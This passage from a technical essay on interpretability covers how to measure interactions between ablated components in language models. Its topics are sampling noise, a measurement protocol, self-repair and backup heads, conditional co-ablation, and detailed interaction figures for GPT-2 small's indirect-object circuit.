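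In 2026, several researchers challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons could be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, because architectural problems and weak tools had made the last layer of an early image model look like an arbitrary mixture. With ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already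 Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

The most relevant evidence for ablation comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" to the output in both cases.

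Other results are less favourable to neurons as units. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and splits it into 24 narrower subunits. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable, but it also sorts a neuron's activity into separate modes where necessary. Its sparsity figures came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23. Larger models needed more neurons on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, though these were a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

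Interaction measurements are affected by whether a neuron has the same role on every prompt or a single role on each prompt that can change between prompts. If Shone and Dunlap are right, an interaction between two neurons on a single prompt will usually concern one identifiable concept, but an average over varied prompts could mix several. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so testing pairs of neurons would miss most of the joint effect, even if every neuron were easy to interpret.

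### Noise and averages

An interaction is harder to measure precisely than an ablation effect because it combines four scores instead of two. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.4σ for an ablation effect and 2σ for an interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the ablation effect takes twice as many prompts.

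Interactions calculated from benchmark accuracy can be noisy when the benchmark is small. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues found that ablating any one of three groups of attention heads raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 40.0% to at least 50.0%. With only 30 problems, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. An interaction calculated from four such scores would have a standard error of about 18 points if their errors were independent.

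Using the same prompts and replacement samples in all four runs removes much of the error. Suppose each prompt shifts the score by the same amount in all four runs, this shift has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and each run also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a different prompt for each run, the standard deviation of the interaction is about 2. With one shared prompt, the common shift cancels and the standard deviation falls to 0.2.

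Aghilar and colleagues call the shared design diamond sampling because the four states can be drawn as a diamond, with the intact state at the top, the two single ablations at the sides and the joint ablation at the bottom. They prove that it reduces the variance when scores joined by an edge, which differ by one ablation, vary together more than scores at opposite corners. This condition doesn't hold in the yes-or-no example, where the two single ablations fail on the same replacement samples and sharing samples raises the variance of one measurement from 0.5 to 1. Sharing is still a sensible default, and a researcher can check the condition from the recorded scores.

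Sharing samples between runs normally affects only the noise. Taking A's and B's replacements from the same prompt is a separate decision, and it changes the quantity being measured, as the yes-or-no example showed. Aghilar and colleagues likewise stress that the set of possible replacement values is part of the definition of the result.

Averaging over more data reduces noise, but opposite effects still cancel. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to establish even the sign of its average effect. Miller and colleagues found a similar spread in the IOI circuit, which matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts.

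The percentage of the intact score that a circuit retains depends on whether scores are averaged before or after converting to percentages. Suppose the logit difference falls from 4 to 3.2 on one prompt and rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on another. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.85 out of 2.05, or 90% retained. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 500%, which average to 290%. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first raised the IOI circuit's score substantially, and that some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Interactions are therefore safer to report in logits than as a percentage of the intact score.

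### A measurement protocol

1. Before running the experiment, specify the components, the replacement values, the score and the set of prompts, along with the claim that the interaction is supposed to support.
2. Run all four conditions on the same prompts with the same replacement samples. State whether A's and B's replacements come from the same source prompt.
3. Publish all four scores as well as the interaction. Readers can then spot floors, harmful components and reversals of direction, and recalculate the result on another scale.
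4. Calculate the interaction separately for each prompt. Report the average, the spread and the share of prompts with each sign. When estimating uncertainty, resample whole sentence templates as well as individual prompts, since prompts from one template are not independent.
5. Repeat the measurement with a second replacement method and a second output scale. If the sign changes, limit the claim to the settings in which it holds.
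6. Compare the activations in later layers with those from ordinary prompts, especially in the joint run. If they fall far outside the normal range, try replacements from more closely matched prompts.
7. Test the interaction on prompts and combinations of ablations that played no part in estimating it. Erramilli recommends adding interaction terms only when an additive model fails this kind of test and the extra terms reduce the error.

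## Self-repair and backup components

Even a carefully designed ablation can understate a component's contribution, because the network can offset part of the damage in the same forward pass. Later heads and MLP layers read the residual stream, so removing a head's output from it changes their inputs and outputs. If those changes push the score back up, the measured damage is smaller than the head's contribution. This effect is called self-repair, and it happens without retraining or any change to the weights.

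Measuring self-repair means comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right answer, with everything after the head held fixed. Its ablation effect also includes every later change. If the replacement value itself adds nothing to that logit, then:

self-repair = direct effect − ablation effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because changes later in the model make up the other 0.3. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would credit the head with less than half of its contribution.

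### The Hydra effect

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were the first known case of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

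McGrath et al. (2023) found that ablation effects were smaller than direct effects for most layers and prompts. They had expected ablation effects to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also break later layers that rely on it. In their examples, ablating an important attention layer caused one later attention layer to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which had been pushing the top answer's logit down, did so less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where repair was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

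The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. But nearly all of that response came from MLP layers, so the figure mostly reflects these layers counteracting the ablated layer's effect less than before, and is not evidence that other heads took over.

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In Pythia-1B, many heads had ablation effects smaller than their direct effects across a million tokens of training data. Later components offset anywhere from almost none to almost all of an ablated head's contribution, depending on the token. Sometimes they overcompensated, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

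### Three mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is normalisation. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. S falls to S′, and every remaining contribution grows by the ratio S/S′. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

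change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit to (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69. The ablation effect is therefore 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

For one head of Pythia-160M, among the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Across models, normalisation offsets an estimated 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because the percentage for each token was capped between 0 and 100 after uncapped averages came out too extreme to interpret. The suggested precaution is to avoid zero ablation or hold the scaling factor fixed.

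Normalisation can shrink single effects without creating much interaction. If the example had a second identical head, and removing both heads raised the ratio to 1.02², the joint effect would be 0.64. The separate effects would add up to 0.62, so the interaction would be only 0.02.

The second mechanism involves a suppressor, a component that lowers logits that earlier components have raised. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain how this works in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output over ordinary web text.

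On the indirect-object task, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" triggers this suppression in both negative name movers, so ablating the name movers removes the trigger. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair by later heads to the two negative name movers. As a check, they replaced only the input that these two heads receive from the name movers, and both then attended almost equally to the two names.

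Neurons can also compensate for an ablated attention head. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect, which the ablation made less negative. The neurons responsible varied by prompt, and none was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

The third mechanism is a backup taking over, as the backup name movers do. McDougall and colleagues concluded from the model's weights that when a name mover copies a name, suppressors attend to that name more and backups attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

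Suppose a primary head P has a direct effect of 1.0, and self-repair offsets 0.7 of it. The ablation effects depend on what does the repairing:

| Other component | P ablated | Other ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that adds 0.7 only when P is gone | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Suppressor that subtracts 0.7 only when P is present | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |

P's ablation effect and the interaction are the same in both rows, but removing the backup as well as P does further damage, while removing the suppressor as well as P does not. Only the backup amounts to a second circuit, because it can produce the answer without P. The suppressor cannot, and normalisation is a rescaling, not a separate component. Even a backup may duplicate only the last step of the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups depend on the same earlier heads to identify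 the repeated name.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups for a set of heads that a researcher already knows about, called the primary set. In their main experiment, the primary set was the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the other 141 heads were candidates. They used zero ablation on 96 indirect-object prompts:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits for the whole vocabulary.
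2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the primary set and record the logits again. These are the new baseline.
4. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set, and record how much the logits change from the new baseline.
5. Summarise each set of changes as one number. This is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts.
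6. Subtract the candidate's number in the intact model from its number after the primary set is gone, and rank the candidates by this growth.

A backup should score high. A head that is irrelevant, or that matters equally in both states, should score near zero. A suppressor that has lost its target should score below zero because its effect has shrunk. The procedure requires 284 runs per prompt and does not use gradients.

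The reason for removing the primary set first is that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove this with an example. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Let b and n be the activations of a backup and an irrelevant head, both equal to 1 unless ablated. The score is:

score = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model, q is 1 and the score is 1 regardless of b. The backup head and the irrelevant head have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so no ranking based on these three measures can distinguish them. Once the primary set is ablated, the score equals b, so ablating the backup head lowers the score by 1, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

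Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to the removed set. Removing three name movers gives seven such terms: three pairwise, three third-order and one fourth-order. The method measures their total without estimating each one separately.

This identity holds for the logit changes, but the ranking score compares the sizes of two changes. The score therefore equals the size of the summed interactions only if the candidate had no effect in the intact model.

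### Backups in the indirect-object circuit

On these prompts, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 2.57. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and their eight documented backups separately and together:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Treating the name movers and the backups as two circuits gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72.

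The backups account for only about half of the repair. Before the ablation, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference. After it, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the total from the 133 other heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The other heads therefore offset slightly more of the loss than the backups did (1.16 against 1.11). These other heads include the two negative name movers, so the result fits the finding that suppressors do a large share of the repair.

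Gong and colleagues score each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen backup is placed above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard method that uses only the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's effect, scored 0.665. Measuring the candidates only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so the before-and-after comparison matters more than the removal itself. Even with conditional co-ablation, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads.

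Several checks support the result:

- **Matched wrong sets.** The high score might reflect any strong disturbance to the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in damage, size of output change and depth. Using these as the primary set gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.
- **Fixed normalisation.** Holding the scaling factors at their intact values raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling did not create the signal.
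- **Freezing.** With the name movers ablated, they held the eight highest-ranked heads at their intact outputs so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

The freezing test shows that the chosen heads' response matters, but not that they are backups. Freezing the top eight heads from the gradient method reduced performance by 1.36, even though none of them was a documented backup.

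The main score is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers, which is how conditional co-ablation finds them too. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference list from the intact model alone, using attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct effects. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, so the result does not depend on the original labels.

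The second list also shows that the proof about dormant backups is limited to facts about each head in isolation. Comparing heads with each other can reveal a backup without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93 on the original labels, almost as high as conditional co-ablation.

### Weaker results elsewhere

No other circuit has a comparable list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure how much repair each head does. They then checked whether growth scores from separate prompts ranked the heads in the same order. They tested name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, with three prompt templates each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was highest for the name movers (+0.204) and close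 to zero for the duplicate-token heads (+0.030). Growth scores are therefore a weak guide to which heads do the most repair in a new circuit.

They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B. In each one they ablated four induction heads plus ten more heads chosen by the method, and measured the damage to the model's ability to continue a repeated random sequence. The chosen heads did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ten random heads, depending on the model. But choosing heads by their individual effects did more damage than the method in three of the eight models, and the best gradient method did slightly more on average (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70). Total damage is also a poor test for backups, because ablating heads that matter all the time would cause a lot of damage too.

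### Learned function or by-product

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore unnecessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

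It is unclear why models develop self-repair. A model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so parameters that only help it cope with such a loss would seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful during training, but they have not tested this.

Rushing and Nanda also first assumed that self-repair was a learned function, but the normalisation result made them more cautious. Rescaling happens whenever an ablation shortens the residual stream, whatever the model has learned. Suppressors are learned, but they have a use in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, although they don't know whether this is why the head formed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise finds that components already oppose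 each other in the intact model. On the indirect-object task, the seven heads that follow the paper's rule for responses to ablation are all counterweights.

Opposition of this kind is common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in five of seven model families. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training went on. When they varied the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer in such a model should weaken the correction that follows, which would look like self-repair. But they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the best-documented cases of self-repair.

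Backups are harder to explain as a by-product. Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to improve it. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead.

Some evidence fits the idea that backup heads contribute less when earlier heads have already done the same job. The backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, so they do not serve only as backups. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they started copying names on the indirect-object task too. Some heads also contribute less when a researcher feeds their own output back into their input, as expected if that output signals that the job is done. However,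 previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups of this kind, and later layers cannot easily repeat a circuit with several dependent steps.

The by-product explanation is therefore well supported for normalisation and suppressors, and more likely than not for backups. A head that contributes nothing on any ordinary text and becomes useful only after damage would be better evidence for a learned repair function, but the backup name movers do not fit that description.

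## Interactions measured in the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit contains backup heads and suppressors, each of which can produce a positive interaction with the name movers. Two 2026 studies measured these interactions directly. Erramilli ablated groups of late heads, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested for interactions between pairs of heads and between the circuit and the rest of the model.

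### Name movers and their backups

Erramilli worked with three groups of attention heads: the three name movers, the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers. The prompts used 128 pairs of names in eight conditions, which combined four sentence wordings with two name orders ("Mary and John ... John" and "John and Mary ... John"). Erramilli ran every condition with both zero and mean ablation, computing the means from ordinary prompts on the same template.

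On the original template, mean ablation gave these results:

| Ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.463 |
| Backups | 0.350 |
| Both groups | 1.869 |

The separate effects add up to 0.813, so the interaction is 1.869 − 0.813 = 1.056, or 1.055 when computed from unrounded values. Ablating the backups has an effect of 0.350 when the name movers are intact and 1.406, about four times as large, when the name movers are also ablated.

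An additive forecast can therefore predict the wrong name. Suppose the intact model favors "Mary" by 1.5 logits. Adding the separate effects predicts that "Mary" will still be ahead by 0.687 after both ablations, but the measured joint effect puts "John" ahead by 0.369. If the effects were the same on every prompt, the forecast would be wrong whenever the intact margin was between 0.813 and 1.869. The average margin in Wang and colleagues' prompts is 3.56, well above that range, so the error matters mainly on prompts with smaller margins.

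### Lost suppression

The interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers is even larger. These are the averages over all eight conditions under mean ablation:

| Ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.304 |
| Negative name movers | −2.270 |
| Both groups | −0.136 |

I = −0.136 − 0.304 + 2.270 = 1.830

The interaction has the same sign as for the backups, but the negative name movers do not substitute for the name movers. Ablating the negative name movers alone improves the model's performance by 2.270 logits, and ablating both groups leaves the margin slightly higher than in the intact model. If the two groups were redundant, ablating both would greatly reduce the margin.

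The interaction comes from copy suppression, which the name movers trigger. When the name movers are ablated, there is less to suppress, so ablating the negative name movers adds only 0.440. The same dependence masks much of the name movers' effect. Ablating them causes a drop of 0.304 in the intact model, but 2.134 when the negative name movers have already been ablated.

Zero ablation gives an interaction of 1.681, similar to that under mean ablation, even though the effect of ablating the name movers alone changes sign. Zero-ablating the negative name movers raises the margin by 2.335, and zero-ablating both groups raises it by 0.769. These values imply that zero-ablating the name movers alone raises the margin by about 0.115, whereas mean-ablating them lowers it by 0.304.

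The ranking of the three group interactions was the same in all eight conditions under both kinds of ablation:

| Groups | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Pairs of heads | Mean-ablation interaction per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 | 6 | 0.305 |
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 | 24 | 0.045 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 | 16 | 0.031 |

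Erramilli calculated the last column to check that group size does not explain the ranking. Its values do not represent the interaction of a typical pair, because each group total also includes terms involving three or more heads.

The three pair interactions do not fully explain the effect of ablating all thirteen heads. Erramilli found a three-way remainder of 0.319 logits under mean ablation (95% interval 0.215 to 0.439) and 0.601 under zero ablation (0.417 to 0.790). The interaction between the name movers and their backups therefore depends on the negative name movers. Under mean ablation, this interaction rises from 1.08 to about 1.40 logits when the negative name movers are also ablated.

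### Full removal and average prediction

An interaction that is large when two whole groups are missing may still do little to improve predictions of partial ablations. Erramilli tested this on 240 subsets of the thirteen heads, using 256 name pairs, one template and mean ablation. The baseline model predicted the damage from the number of heads missing in each group. It could fit, for example, losing four backup heads doing more than twice the damage of losing two, but it could not let one group's effect depend on another.

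Erramilli then added interaction terms, each the product of the fractions missing from two groups. The table shows how well the models predicted subsets they had not been fitted to.

| Model | R² | Average error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| With name movers × backups | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| With name movers × negative name movers | 0.887 | 0.259 |
| With backups × negative name movers | 0.754 | 0.386 |
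| With all three terms | 0.907 | 0.236 |

Giving each head its own additive effect raised R² only to 0.759, so the baseline fell short mainly because it lacked interactions, not because it used head counts. The backup term gave a small but consistent gain, improving predictions in 199 of 200 splits of the data, compared with all 200 for the term with the negative name movers.

The gain is small partly because few subsets come close to removing both groups. If each head had an independent 50% chance of being ablated, only one subset in 2,048 would remove all three name movers and all eight backups. Erramilli included extra subsets with at least two name movers missing, but most subsets still leave some of the eleven heads in place.

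The additive model also absorbs part of any interaction. If half the backups are usually missing, the name movers' curve already includes the backups' average influence on the name movers' effect. An interaction term helps only to the extent that the missing fractions of name movers and backups both vary around their averages, and the missing fraction varies less in a group of eight than in a group of two.

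The same 50% example shows how much this matters. The variance of the missing fraction is 1/12 for the three name movers, 1/32 for the eight backups and 1/8 for the two negative name movers. If the interaction is proportional to the product of the two fractions, the variance that the additive model cannot capture is:

- **Name movers and backups:** 1.08² × 1/12 × 1/32 ≈ 0.003
- **Name movers and negative name movers:** 1.83² × 1/12 × 1/8 ≈ 0.035

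The second figure is more than eleven times the first, although the interaction is only 1.7 times as large. Erramilli chose the subsets differently, and the actual gain in R² was about six times as large (0.135 compared with 0.022).

Which interaction matters more therefore depends on the planned intervention. Leaving out the backup interaction causes an error of about one logit when a researcher removes the name movers and all their backups. For a researcher who ablates varied subsets, the interaction with the negative name movers improves predictions much more than the backup interaction does. The prediction results may not hold for other templates or other mixtures of subsets.

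### The circuit against the other 118 heads

As noted earlier, ablating all 144 heads costs 3.68 logits, less than the 4.75 for the circuit's 26 heads alone. Subtracting the separate effects of the circuit and the other 118 heads, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured with resample ablation at every token position, gives the interaction:

I = 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51

The unrounded scores give an interaction of −2.52. This is larger in magnitude than the effect of ablating the other heads alone, so ablating them lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated too.

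A likely explanation is that the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name. With all 144 heads replaced, attention no longer carries "Mary" or "John" to the end of the sentence, so the logit difference should be close to zero on average. This would put the intact score at about 3.7, near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured. Ablating only the circuit would then lower the score to about −1.1, so the model would favour "John". The other heads still process the original sentence, where "John" appears twice, but the heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name are ablated.

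This result complicates the common practice of judging a circuit by how much of a behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. By that measure, the circuit would account for 129% of the effect of all the attention heads. The extra 29% reflects the behaviour of the remaining heads and is not further evidence that the circuit is complete.

### Heads that pass on the repeated-name signal

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between individual heads. They paired each of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply the signal for this. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% interval excluded zero.

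The strongest interaction was between induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Ablating 5.5 causes a drop of 1.08 in the intact model but only 0.58 when 8.6 is also ablated, so nearly half of its effect depends on 8.6. The order of the layers and Wang and colleagues' path patching are the evidence that 5.5 supplies 8.6 and not the reverse.

Adding up the published pair values shows how much of each upstream head's effect could depend on the S-inhibition heads as a group:

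| Upstream head | Effect when ablated alone | Sum of its interactions with the four S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (induction) | 1.082 | −1.013 |
| 3.0 (duplicate token) | 0.544 | −0.446 |
| 4.11 (previous token) | 0.451 | −0.495 |
| 6.9 (induction) | 0.443 | −0.520 |
| 5.9 (induction) | 0.380 | −0.402 |
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | 0.181 | −0.147 |
| 0.10 (duplicate token) | 0.172 | −0.181 |
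| 5.8 (induction) | 0.106 | −0.223 |
| 2.2 (previous token) | 0.059 | −0.060 |

If a head affected the output only through the four S-inhibition heads, ablating all four would reduce its effect to zero, so its interaction with the group would equal its separate effect with the sign reversed. For eight of the nine heads, all except 5.8, the sum of the pairwise interactions with the S-inhibition heads is within 20% of that value, as expected if nearly all of their influence passes through S-inhibition. These sums leave out higher-order interactions, so a direct test would require ablating all four S-inhibition heads together.

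### Harm that depends on other heads

The S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with both negative name movers, ranging from 0.112 to 0.630. Without head 8.6, the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62 logits, and that done by 11.10 falls from 0.83 to 0.41. This is probably because S-inhibition helps the model predict "Mary", and the negative name movers suppress that prediction.

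The effect of head 10.7 also depends on the name movers. Ablating 10.7 raises the margin by 1.25 when the name movers are intact but lowers it by 0.27 when they are ablated, so the head becomes helpful without them. This implies an interaction of 1.52. Erramilli's values for both negative name movers together were 1.83 and 1.68, so the dependence appears under resample, mean and zero ablation.

The negative name movers and the upstream heads both have a positive mediated interaction with the rest of the model, but their interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Pair measurements are necessary to detect this difference.

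### Which backups take over

Wang and colleagues describe all eight backup heads as taking on the name movers' role when the name movers are missing. Gong and colleagues likewise attribute the small damage from ablating the name movers to compensation by the eight documented backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each backup separately and found that only some of them matter more once the name movers are gone:

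| Backup head | What it does in the intact model | Effect with name movers | Effect without name movers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and favours "John" | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
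| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have almost the same effect in both states. The largest change is in head 11.2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model. More than half of its interaction comes from the loss of this harmful effect, and the rest comes from the head becoming helpful.

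The results for individual heads are compatible with a strong group effect. The eight interactions add up to 1.06, close to Erramilli's group value of 1.055, although the match is probably a coincidence because the prompts and ablations differed. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about 81% of the sum. A group can therefore compensate for the name movers even if several of its members contribute little to the change.

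Wang and colleagues also defined the group in a way that allowed for such differences. They chose the eight heads with the largest direct effects on the logit difference, measured after removing the name movers, so a head whose effect was already large could qualify even if the removal barely changed it. They noted that the heads behaved differently from one another in the intact model.

A head's interaction also depends on which name movers are removed. Head 11.2 has an interaction of 0.596 when all three are removed, but only 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero, when 9.9 is the only one removed. The pattern is reversed for head 10.10, whose interaction is 0.050 when only 9.9 is removed and about zero when all three are. A search that removed one name mover at a time would therefore miss the largest response and list 10.10 as a backup.

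The tests on single heads may also underestimate the effect of some backups. When one backup is ablated after the name movers, the other seven could compensate for it, and so could later heads. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' combined direct contribution to the margin roughly tripled after the name movers were removed, but a larger direct contribution need not produce a larger ablation effect if other heads compensate.

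The type of ablation is another possible source of disagreement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* places replacement values on a scale where +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal from a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Suppose a component's activation is 6 on one prompt and 2 on its partner. The neutral point is the midpoint, 4, so replacing the activation with 2 gives −1, while zero ablation gives −2. Zero ablation would give a different value for another pair of prompts.

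A head that responds in proportion to this signal could therefore look harmful, inactive or helpful depending on the ablation. The paper's seven counterweight heads behave this way, which fits 11.2's change from harmful to helpful. But the paper claims a straight-line relationship only between −1 and +1, and three other heads that the intervention could reach did not follow the rule.

Mean ablation has a similar complication because the average depends on the prompts used. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names because an average over ordinary indirect-object prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Erramilli averaged over ordinary prompts, which may leave more task information in place.

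For the group of heads, however, the type of ablation seems to matter less than the experimental setup. Erramilli measured an interaction between the name movers and the backups of 1.08 with mean ablation and 1.27 with zero ablation. Gong and colleagues also used zero ablation, but on different prompts, and the interaction calculated from their figures is 0.72. The two zero-ablation results therefore differ by 0.55, almost three times the 0.19 difference between Erramilli's two methods. All three values support the claim that the eight backup heads take over as a group, but the evidence that each head does so is much weaker.

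## Whether circuits act independently in other tasks and models

The heads of the indirect-object circuit clearly depend on one another, but this is only one task in one small model. Circuits elsewhere could be independent in two senses. The effect of ablating two circuits together on a given task could equal the sum of their separate effects, so that their interaction is zero. Or ablating a circuit could impair performance on its own task without affecting other tasks.

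Neuropsychologists test for this second kind of independence by looking for a double dissociation. If a patient with brain damage understands speech but can't produce it fluently, that is weak evidence that the brain handles the two abilities separately, because speaking may be harder and so more easily impaired by any damage. That explanation becomes implausible if a second patient, with damage elsewhere, speaks fluently but understands little. The equivalent test for a neural network is to ablate circuits A and B separately and measure performance on two tasks, X and Y. The circuits show a double dissociation if ablating A hurts X much more than Y and ablating B hurts Y much more than X.

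Neither kind of independence implies the other, as these invented ablation effects show:

| Case | Task | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuits | X | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared circuits | Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual backups | X | 2 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| Mutual backups | Y | 0 | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The shared circuits have additive effects, but neither is specific to either task. The mutual backups show a perfect double dissociation, yet each performs part of the other's function when the other is ablated. A double dissociation uses only single ablations, so it can't detect this compensation.

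### Damage to other tasks

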